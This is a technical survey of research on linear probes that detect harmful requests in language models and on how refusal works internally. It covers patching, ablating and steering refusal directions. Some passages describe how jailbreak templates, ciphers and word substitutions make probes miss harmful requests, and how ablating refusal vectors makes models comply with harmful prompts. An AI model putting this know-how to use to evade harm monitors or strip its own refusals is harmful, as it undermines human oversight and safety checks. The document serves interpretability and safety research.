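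Beating the word-counting baseline is weaker evidence for a harm representation than it may seem. A word counter trained on a few hundred prompts has no information about words it never saw, but the language model has learned from its own training text that "strangle" is related to "kill". A probe on the model's activations can therefore respond to alarming words that were absent from the probe's training data. A stricter baseline would use activations from a point where the model has barely begun to combine words. Wang and colleagues came close to this with probes on the first layer of three models. These reached 94.2% to 97.9% accuracy on familiar data, only a few points below probes on the last layer, so classifying the prompts in those collections requires very little of what the later layers compute.

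### Testing on collections the probe has not seen

A probe that tracks harm should keep working on harmful requests from datasets it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on three other datasets. Across seven models, accuracy was 79.2% to 95.2% on Dolly, which is harmless, but only 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench and 0.0% to 30.5% on HarmBench, which are harmful.

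When every prompt in a collection is harmful, a probe's accuracy is the share of prompts it flags, and this is most informative alongside its false alarm rate. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts, but only 1.2% of AdvBench's harmful ones and none of HarmBench's, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. The form of the prompts probably explains much of this. The probe's harmful examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, which consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that learned to associate questions with harm would fail to flag most prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench.

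Such a failure may come from the probe's training data rather than the model. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) also probed Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, but took its training prompts from SafeSwitch, an existing monitoring system. Across Llama and two other models, these probes caught 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench. The activations therefore contained enough information to flag these requests, but Wang and colleagues' probes had not learned to use it from their training data. However, Doda's probes also flagged 23.0% to 36.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, so they were not detecting harm alone.

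More varied training data helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and trained on all the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across the four main models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

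Part of the reason is that a probe can detect which collection a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the source of a prompt from raw activations with 89% accuracy, and several collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so for those the source determined the label. But accuracy fell at least as much, by 12.5 points, in collections that contained both kinds of prompt. Reweighting the training examples and removing the directions that identified a collection did not eliminate the drop.

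### Removing the words that predict the label

A researcher can also remove the dangerous words and check whether the probe's output changes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new prompts were harmless, but the probes classified only 8.0% to 37.0% of them correctly and flagged the rest as harmful.

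Then GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts so that they no longer had the sentence form of the originals. The table gives the share of correct answers at each stage, for probes that used Alpaca as their harmless training data:

| Model | Source of prompts | Original, harmful (%) | Harmless, same form (%) | Harmless, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
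| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of harmful requests. The rewrites support only the claim about phrasing. They removed the trigger word along with the harm, so a probe that counted trigger words would have passed this test. They kept the sentence form and any leftover vocabulary. The recovery after rewording also suggests that the probes learned phrasing, but the experiment did not include harmful requests reworded in the same manner. Without that comparison, the high scores in the last column could just mean that the probes label anything in GPT-4o's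 phrasing harmless.

Some of the rewrites are also nearly nonsensical, and it is unclear how a probe should score them. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money".

Probes for other properties have also responded to the form of the text instead of the property they were meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. It used a two-by-two set of prompts that partly controlled for format and genre, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

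Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which they offer as evidence that the probes respond to trigger words. Words like "kill" could explain this result, but many of those prompts are also short "how do I" questions, and the probes had already proved sensitive to phrasing. Isolating the effect of the words would require harmless questions that have the same form but lack those words, as it would for XSTest's refusal rates.

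Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were malicious, and the models answered 96.5% to 100% correctly. They inferred that the models understand harm and that the probes don't pick up this understanding. That may be true, but surface patterns can already distinguish many of the malicious prompts from the harmless ones in these four collections, and the paper doesn't report results of this test for the harmless rewrites or XSTest. The overlap between harmful prompts and harmless rewrites in their plots of the activations doesn't settle the matter either, because such plots show the directions in which activations vary most, and a harm representation could lie in a direction in which they vary much less.

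#### An AUROC far below chance

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper, describes probes as "sophisticated keyword counters". It reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models after the researchers removed highly predictive words.

A probe with no useful information left would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that in more than nine out of ten pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmless prompt received the higher score. Reversing the probe's ranking would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separated the two groups very well.

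Uneven editing could cause this. If the harmful prompts lose their most alarming words and the harmless ones keep milder ones, such as "weapon" in a history question, the harmless prompts contain more of what the probe responds to. Deleting words may also lower the harmful prompts' scores by making the prompts shorter or ungrammatical. Or some remaining cue may have accompanied harm in the training data and harmlessness in the test data. Tsatsos's results show that a cue can easily reverse. Ranking XSTest prompts by length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.508, but the AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across eight groups of prompts. Deleting the same number of neutral words from the harmful and harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

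Even a clean deletion can remove the harm along with the words. "How do I make a" no longer asks for anything dangerous, so a probe that tracked harm perfectly should also give it a low score. The fall reported in *The Illusion of Intent* therefore shows that the scores depended on the deleted words, but not whether those words mattered in themselves or as part of a dangerous request. *ObserverBench* reports the same difficulty inside the model. In its discarded test, removing the directions that encoded words also removed the signal it was meant to detect.

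*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* avoids part of this problem by studying how a model behaves instead of what a user asks. It tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that gave the behavior away, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. They also trained models to show a behavior without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Because these models still showed the behavior without the telltale text, the near-chance result for sandbagging is better evidence that the probe had relied on that text. These results don't settle whether probes for harmful requests are equally dependent on text, since a request has to express its harm in words somehow.

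### Pairs that share their vocabulary

A control that keeps the words and changes the harm avoids the problem with deletion. A worried owner might ask "Could my neighbor poison my dog without my noticing?", and someone planning a crime might ask "Could I poison my neighbor's dog without his noticing?" The two questions use nearly the same words, so a word counter gives them almost the same score.

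XSTest's safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts come close to this design, and Tsatsos used them to compare probes with lexical baselines. The prompts form eight groups, each with its own kind of alarming vocabulary, which appears in both safe and unsafe requests. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. Probes on four models reached average AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. The probes scored higher in every group for every model. This is good evidence that activations contain information about harm beyond the alarming words, but a pair such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" still differs in its object, so a probe could be responding to the word "person".

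The advantage was smaller when the probes were trained on XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, where they had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier had 0.640. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions, 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, and 59% to 81% of its harmful ones. Their scores thus rose both with how alarming a request looked and with actual harm. The 29% to 42% may overstate the errors, given the doubts about OR-Bench's labels. All four models were base models, so these results don't show whether refusal in the later chat models uses the signal.

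*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) applied a similar test to the case of people who handle harmful material for legitimate reasons, such as security researchers who collect dangerous instructions to test a model. It used 70 pairs of requests written on a shared topic and in a similar form, where one asks for a harmful action and the other for a harmless one. The paper concludes that probes trained on broad collections can detect risky material but not whether the context makes a request acceptable. It also checked whether classifiers without access to activations lose as much performance on the pairs as the probes do. If they do, the loss reflects how different the pairs are from the training data and is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

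Pairs can serve for training as well as testing. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs so that it cannot rely on shortcuts. A simple form of such training would minimize, for each pair,

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmless}})}\right).$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common. A probe that responded only to shared words would score both prompts equally, and its loss would stay at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however large its weights became. To lower its loss, the probe has to use something that differs between the two prompts. In a pilot study, the method substantially improved performance on pairs with the same vocabulary. It should also make the probe more sensitive to any accidental difference that recurs across the pairs, for example if the harmless versions always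 mention a job or a novel.

### Random labels

Concern about what probes really measure is older than chat models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, by memorizing which words are usually nouns. So they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, a probe could succeed only by memorizing. They defined

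$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}.$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe that used a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorizing random tags, which is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

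Later work questioned the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the random task for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. Accuracy on the random task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is still a standard control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reading a probe's accuracy against it.

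Random labels are of limited use for telling whether a probe detects words or harm. They reveal a probe that is powerful enough to learn arbitrary labels. But a linear probe that has only learned the direction for "bomb" would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would have high selectivity while counting words. The problem is that the real labels correlate with both vocabulary and harm, and changing the probe's capacity does not separate the two.

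### Requiring more than one suspicious word

Some probes score the text after every token so that a monitor can stop a harmful exchange before it ends. These probes are especially prone to reacting to single words. The vector at "kill" cannot reflect the words that follow, so any probe must give it the same score in "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbor?"

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes monitors for detecting harmful output, reduces the effect by averaging scores over a sliding window of neighboring tokens. But its training loss gives most weight to the windows with the highest scores. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argued that a few technical terms can still dominate the result, and changed the training so that several windows have to agree. Let $m_1 \ge m_2 \ge \dots$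 be the average scores of all windows of 16 neighboring tokens, sorted from highest to lowest. In training, the score for a whole exchange is the mean of the top eight:

$$s = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_8}{8}.$$ A second term in the loss penalizes uneven scores, but only in harmless exchanges, where isolated spikes are usually false alarms.

On biology test sets, this raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 97.40% to 98.21%. The gain was much larger at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. A version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% rose from 65.35% to 82.15%, and most of that gain came from averaging the top windows.

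He and colleagues also built a test aimed at trigger words. They combined 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors, and kept 448 prompts that a model judged clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this test than on the ordinary biology sets, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new method beat the sliding-window probe by 1.53 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3 8B. It therefore reduced the dependence on single words only slightly, though it improved the probe considerably overall.

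The formula may explain this, because a window ends at every token, so a single word falls inside 16 consecutive windows. The eight highest-scoring windows may all contain that word. The method favors high scores sustained over several tokens, but it doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the text. It still misclassified some conversations about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease, and some long professional discussions full of technical terms.

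In another experiment, He and colleagues separated words from their spelling by testing probes on messages in five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B could not read. AUROCs were close to chance, between 57% and 67%. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probes reached 96% to 99% without retraining. The probes were therefore responding to something the model computes from the text, not to particular strings of characters. That something could still be the presence of an alarming word, since a model that decodes a cipher recovers the words along with the request.

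In chemistry, probes on MLP outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream on the low-false-alarm measure. A weak result from a residual-stream probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Signals that a probe at the last token misses

Many probes are applied only at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request. Fomin's results show that the exact position can matter a lot. When HarmBench was the held-out collection, accuracy was 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last template token. But for a collection of attacks hidden in emails, accuracy was 71% at the user's last token and 29% at the template token.

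Doda tested the probes on harmful requests placed inside jailbreaks, which surround a request with role play or other misleading text. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which was not part of the training data. When Doda put the same requests into jailbreak templates, detection fell to 86.9% for Mistral 7B, 72.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.6% for OLMo 3 7B. Giving the probe a wider internal layer raised detection by 5.8 points for Llama, hardly changed it for Mistral and lowered it for OLMo, so limited probe capacity was not the main cause of the drop.

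Doda then applied the same probes at earlier positions. In 279 of the missed prompts, the original request could be located inside the template, and the probe gave a high score there every time. Doda interprets this as evidence of harm that is visible at the request but no longer visible at the end of the prompt. But the probes also gave a high score somewhere in every one of XSTest's safe prompts. For Llama, the highest score within a safe prompt averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token. A high score at the harmful request is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm.

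Changes in the activations over the prompt were more informative. Doda compressed each token's vector to 64 numbers, then fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful training prompts and another to harmless ones. These models describe a sequence as moves between a few unobserved states. A new prompt counts as harmful if its sequence fits the harmful model better than the harmless one by a large enough margin. This method caught 97.0% to 98.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6.0% to 15.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, fewer than half as many as the last-token probes flagged.

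Only harmful prompts used jailbreak templates, so the method may have responded partly to the templates, which are longer and more elaborate than XSTest's questions. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would show how much of the improvement comes from the requests.

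## Replacing, removing and adding activations to test what refusal uses

To test whether refusal uses the information a probe finds about harm, researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the reply changes. They can replace the activation with one from another prompt, remove a direction from it, or add a direction to it.

Information about harm can be easiest to read in a layer where changing it has little effect on refusal. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested this on 32 harmful prompts by replacing the part of the activation typical of harmful prompts with the part typical of benign ones. At layer 14, the replacement made Gemma 2 2B comply with 88% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B with 91%. At the layers that separated harmful from benign prompts most clearly, it made them comply with 22% and 16%.

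### Activation patching

Patching needs a recipient prompt and a donor prompt. For example, the recipient could be "How do I kill a Python process?" and the donor "How do I stop a Python process?" The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the donor and store the activation of one component, such as the output of one layer's MLP at the last template token.
2. Run the model on the recipient and measure how strongly it leans toward refusing.
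3. Run the recipient again with the stored activation in place of the component's own, let the later layers compute as usual, and repeat the measurement.

Many studies measure refusal from the probabilities $p_t$ of the reply's first token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, use the score

$$y = \ln \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t - \ln \sum_{t \notin \mathcal{R}} p_t,$$

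where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry". The score is positive when the model is more likely than not to begin with one of them. Like phrase searching, it can mistake a sympathetic opening for a refusal.

Let $A$ be the recipient, $B$ the donor and $C$ the component. Changing the whole prompt from $A$ to $B$ has a total effect on the score, and the part that passes through $C$ is the component's indirect effect:

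$$\text{total} = y(B) - y(A), \qquad \text{indirect}_C = y(A;\, C \leftarrow B) - y(A).$$

The notation $C \leftarrow B$ means that $C$ takes the value it had on the donor. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives a normalized effect, as in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). Suppose the recipient scores 2, the donor −4 and the patched run −1. The indirect effect is then −3 and the total effect is −6, so the normalized effect is 50%. The normalized effects of different components need not add up to 100%, because a later component may only pass on what an earlier one wrote.

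A large share is not always informative. If a researcher copies the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer, the recipient produces the donor's first word. The share is then 100%, but the researcher learns no more than they would from sending the donor prompt to the model.

A second intervention can show which later components a patch's effect depends on. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention outputs at several layers of a benign prompt with those from a matched harmful prompt. They then repeated the patch while holding some later MLPs at their original outputs. Of 100 benign prompts, Gemma 4 12B refused 14 without the patch, 58 with it, and 16 with the patch and those MLPs held fixed. Qwen3-8B refused 11, 39 and 14.

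Most of the effect in these two models therefore passed through later MLPs, but it was less clear which ones mattered. In Gemma, holding the selected MLPs fixed blocked 82% of the shift toward refusal, but holding a random set of later MLPs fixed still blocked 74%. The experiment also used only one harmful donor for each benign prompt, so it could not show whether the patched activations carried information about alarming words or about harm.

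### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation and steering need no donor. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is a direction of length 1, ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, while steering adds a multiple of it:

$$\text{ablation: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}, \qquad \text{steering: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

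Ablating a direction tests whether refusal depends on it, and steering, which adds more of the direction, tests whether that can cause refusal. Researchers usually ablate at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back, but steering at one layer is often enough. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) compares the effects of both with those of random directions of the same size, because any large enough change can disturb a reply.

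Removing information from an activation and replacing it can give different results. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removing the part typical of harmful prompts at layer 14, without adding the part typical of benign prompts, produced no compliance in Gemma and 34% compliance in Llama. A direction that has no effect when ablated may still affect refusal when the activation along it is set to a different value.

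Researchers can also patch a single direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ and leave the rest of the recipient's activation alone:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_A + (\hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_B - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_A)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}.$$

### Why "bomb" and "cake" cannot settle the question

Researchers often compare the prompts "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a cake?" If patching in a component's activations from the cake prompt stops the model from refusing the bomb prompt, that component carried something that refusal depends on. This could be the word "bomb" or an estimate of harm, because the two prompts differ in both. Testing a hundred similar pairs, such as "gun" and "bread", would make the measurement more precise but leave the same ambiguity.

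Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used 51 pairs of this kind, including requests to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They looked for attention heads, the units within an attention step, that attended more to the changed word when it was the harmful one. They then patched the outputs of these "harmful detection heads" between the two prompts. In five of six models, patching from the harmless prompt into the harmful one closed 20% to 35% of the gap in a later refusal signal, and patching the other way closed 39% to 71%. In the sixth, Llama 3 8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%.

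This is good evidence that the heads influence refusal, but not that they detect harm. The selection rule would also pick a head that responds to the word "bomb" in any sentence. Chu and colleagues also tested the heads on harmless prompts from OR-Bench. In the three models they tested, the signal was only about a quarter to a third as strong as on harmful prompts. But OR-Bench's rewriting can drop the alarming word, so a head that detects words could give a weak signal there too. Harmless prompts that kept the word "bomb" would be a better test.

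### A design with two kinds of donor

A better experiment starts from a harmless prompt that contains a trigger word and that the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" One donor prompt should be harmless and contain the same trigger word, such as "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" Another should be harmful and not contain the word, such as the question about putting something in a roommate's tea.

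The table gives what each account predicts when a researcher patches the same component from each donor into the refused prompt. It is a derivation from the two accounts, not a set of experimental results:

| Donor | Component carries the trigger word | Component carries the estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, harmless | Refusal continues | Refusal falls |
| No trigger word, harmful | Refusal falls | Refusal continues |
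| No trigger word, harmless | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |

In the harm column, the model refuses the Python question because it has overestimated the harm. The weeds donor replaces that estimate with a low one, and the tea donor replaces it with another high one. The last row only checks that patching this component can change the reply. If the weeds and tea donors both partly lower refusal, the component probably carries information about both trigger words and harm.

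The predictions assume that the model answers the weeds question and refuses the tea question. If it misses the danger in the tea question, that donor carries a low estimate of harm, and refusal would decrease under both accounts. Answering the weeds question shows that "kill" is not always enough to cause refusal, but a component may still carry a signal about the word even if other information, such as the gardening topic, outweighs it. The experiment therefore tests what one component contributes, not whether the whole model relies on words.

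Swapping the two prompts' vectors at the word "kill" changes nothing, because the prompts are identical up to and including that word. The template tokens are a better place to patch, preferably in the middle layers, because a patch in the last layers mostly copies the donor prompt's reply.

The donors also differ in topic and phrasing, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that even the harmless wording left over from a harmful request can cause refusals. Each kind of donor should therefore include several topics and match the recipient's phrasing as closely as possible. A paraphrase of the recipient that the model also refuses is a useful control. If patching from the paraphrase lowers refusal, the patch itself is disrupting the model.

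No published study appears to have run this two-donor test on refusal. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used a related design to study how a word's familiar meaning interferes when a prompt redefines the word. The study patched in activations from a prompt with a neutral word and used activations from an unrelated item as a control.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* patched activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo, restricting some patches to chosen directions. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full patch's effect on refusal. Sixteen directions of moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on moral judgment. This supports the claim that OLMo's refusals depend more on harm than on moral content in general. But one example pair replaces "synthesizing a dangerous toxin" with "safely storing household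 cleaning chemicals", which changes the alarming words along with the harm. Information about words could therefore account for some of the harm direction's effect, and for some of the two thirds it did not reproduce.

### A separate vector for false refusals

If words and harm affected refusal through different directions, a developer could remove one and keep the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues attempted something similar. They started with the refusal direction, which they call the true refusal vector, and used the same method to build a false refusal vector from harmless prompts. For the false refusal vector, they averaged the activations on 128 OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the model leaned toward refusing and subtracted the average for ordinary Alpaca instructions.

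The two vectors overlapped, so they removed the shared part. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as the true refusal vector at the same layer and position, and $\mathbf{w}$ as the false refusal vector, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, $\mathbf{w}'$ is perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The researchers tried candidates from many layers and positions and kept the one whose removal lowered false refusals most. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B complied after each ablation. The XSTest column covers 66 safe prompts that this model was especially likely to refuse.

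| Vector removed | Harmful prompts (%) | OR-Bench-Hard (%) | XSTest, safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| True refusal vector | 93.0 | 100 | 93.0 |
| False refusal vector | 46.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
| False refusal vector, made orthogonal | 3.1 | 65.6 | 57.6 |

Removing the original false refusal vector also made the model comply with almost half of the harmful prompts, so true and false refusals share much of their mechanism. Removing the orthogonalized vector still eliminated about 60% of the false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard and barely affected true refusals. The two kinds of refusal are therefore partly separable in this model.

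The separation was weaker in the four other models, where compliance with OR-Bench-Hard rose by 13 to 26 points and compliance with harmful prompts changed by no more than 3. On the XSTest prompts, which were not used to build the vector, compliance rose by only 1.5 to 10.6 points. The paper's comparison of all five models also gives a lower XSTest figure for Llama 2 7B, 42.4%. Some of what the vector captured may therefore be specific to OR-Bench.

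Lowering $\lambda$ leaves more of the shared part in the vector. When a user asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at $\lambda = 1$, answered with odd warnings about the fish's health at 0.8, and gave ordinary instructions at 0.6. In most of the models, lowering $\lambda$ also made them comply with more harmful requests. Llama 2 13B was an exception, which suggests that its two vectors overlapped less to begin with.

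#### What the orthogonal vector could represent

It is tempting to treat the orthogonal vector as the model's response to trigger words, but a simplified calculation shows why it may be something else. Suppose that $\mathbf{a}$ stands for alarming words and $\mathbf{d}$ for harm, that both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the true refusal vector is an equal blend, $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$. Let the false refusal vector be purely about words, so $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{a}$. Then

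$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{a} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d}).$$

This vector represents alarming words minus harm. A typical harmful request contains both, so its activation $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$ has no component along $\mathbf{w}'$ and ablation leaves it unchanged. But ablation maps a harmless request with an alarming word, $\mathbf{a}$, and a harmful request without one, $\mathbf{d}$, to the same activation, $\frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})$.

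Real activations are more complicated than this calculation, but if the ablation works this way, its side effects should be largest on harmful requests without alarming words. The study did not test this. Its harmful prompts came from collections such as AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which were not designed to avoid such words.

#### Specificity under attack

An intervention is specific if it changes only the behavior it targets. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested three kinds of specificity in methods that reduce over-refusal: whether a model keeps its general abilities, whether it still refuses ordinary harmful requests, and whether it still does so when the request comes with a jailbreak. One of their five methods was the orthogonalized ablation. The table gives its results before and after ablation, with safety measured by a separate classifier that looks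 for harmful content in the replies:

| Model | Compliance on OR-Bench-Hard (%) | Safety on harmful prompts (%) | Safety with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The intervention looks precise on ordinary harmful prompts. But when jailbreaks were added, it lowered safety in all four models, as did each of the other four methods. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones, at least in a two-dimensional plot for Qwen. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore also affect disguised harmful ones. So true and false refusals are harder to separate than tests on plain requests suggest.

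### Misleading effects and missing effects

An intervention can change refusal by a route that ordinary prompts don't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified this problem for patches along a single direction. Suppose that $\mathbf{u}$ carries information about harm that later layers ignore, while $\mathbf{m}$ can cause refusal but has the value zero on every ordinary prompt. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the donor has $\mathbf{u} = 1$ and the recipient has $\mathbf{u} = 0$, patching along $\hat{\mathbf{v}} = (\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{m})/\sqrt{2}$ gives

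$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{m}.$$

The patch activates $\mathbf{m}$, a dormant pathway, and the model refuses. A researcher might conclude that the model uses information about harm through $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, even though it never uses $\mathbf{u}$. Patching $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch would have any effect.

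In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. They dispute when such a result is an illusion, but the check is still worth making. It matters most for directions found by optimizing their effect on refusal. A direction computed as the difference between two averages is less likely to produce an illusion, because anything with the same average in both groups cancels out.

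The opposite error is to conclude that a component doesn't matter because changing it has little effect, when later parts of the model may have counteracted the change. Weng and colleagues saw signs of this when they patched attention and then held some later attention outputs at their original values. The patch's effect grew by 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Qwen3-8B, so the later attention had been reducing it. In Gemma 4 12B, the effect shrank by 19%.

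Refusal may also depend on several components at once. In OLMo, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that the most influential attention head accounted for only 12% of the heads' measured contribution, and that it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Removing any one of them would probably change few refusals. A patch can also be applied at too late a layer to affect refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching out harmful content had a consistent effect on refusal at earlier layers but not at layer 16.

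Large interventions create a different problem because they push activations outside the model's normal range. When Chu and colleagues doubled the output of selected detection and refusal heads, Llama 2 gave safe replies to 85% of harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. When they quadrupled the output of the refusal heads instead, the figure fell to 5%. These heads support refusal, so the drop probably occurred because the model no longer worked normally.

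Steering has the same weakness. If a vector makes a model refuse nearly everything, we learn little from its effect about what distinguishes the prompts that the model normally refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering a Gemma model along four refusal directions led it to refuse 20% to 27% of harmless prompts at a strength of 10, and 88% to 100% at a strength of 100. *PatchBench* (2026) also found that steering every prompt toward refusal noticeably worsened performance on benign prompts.

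Adding an activation at the same strength can have a mild effect in one model and an extreme effect in another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies refusals to answer questions beyond a model's knowledge, found that usable strengths differed by a factor of about ten between small models, partly because their activations differed in size.

Automatic scoring can hide the damage that steering does to a model's replies. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with an independent judge. The two agreed on 78% of replies overall but only 50% at the highest steering strength, where many replies were repetitive nonsense. Such text contains no refusal phrase, so the search counts it as an answer. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths and read some of the replies.

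### Models that reason before they answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. An intervention can then affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning, which the model reads as it continues. Let $y(s, z)$ be the refusal score, where $s$ is 1 if the researcher intervenes on the activations during the answer and 0 otherwise, $z_0$ is the original reasoning and $z_1$ is the reasoning written under the intervention. Then

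$$\text{direct} = y(1,z_0)-y(0,z_0), \qquad \text{through the text} = y(0,z_1)-y(0,z_0).$$

The total effect is $y(1,z_1)-y(0,z_0)$. It may not equal the sum of the other two effects, because changed activations and changed reasoning can reinforce each other.

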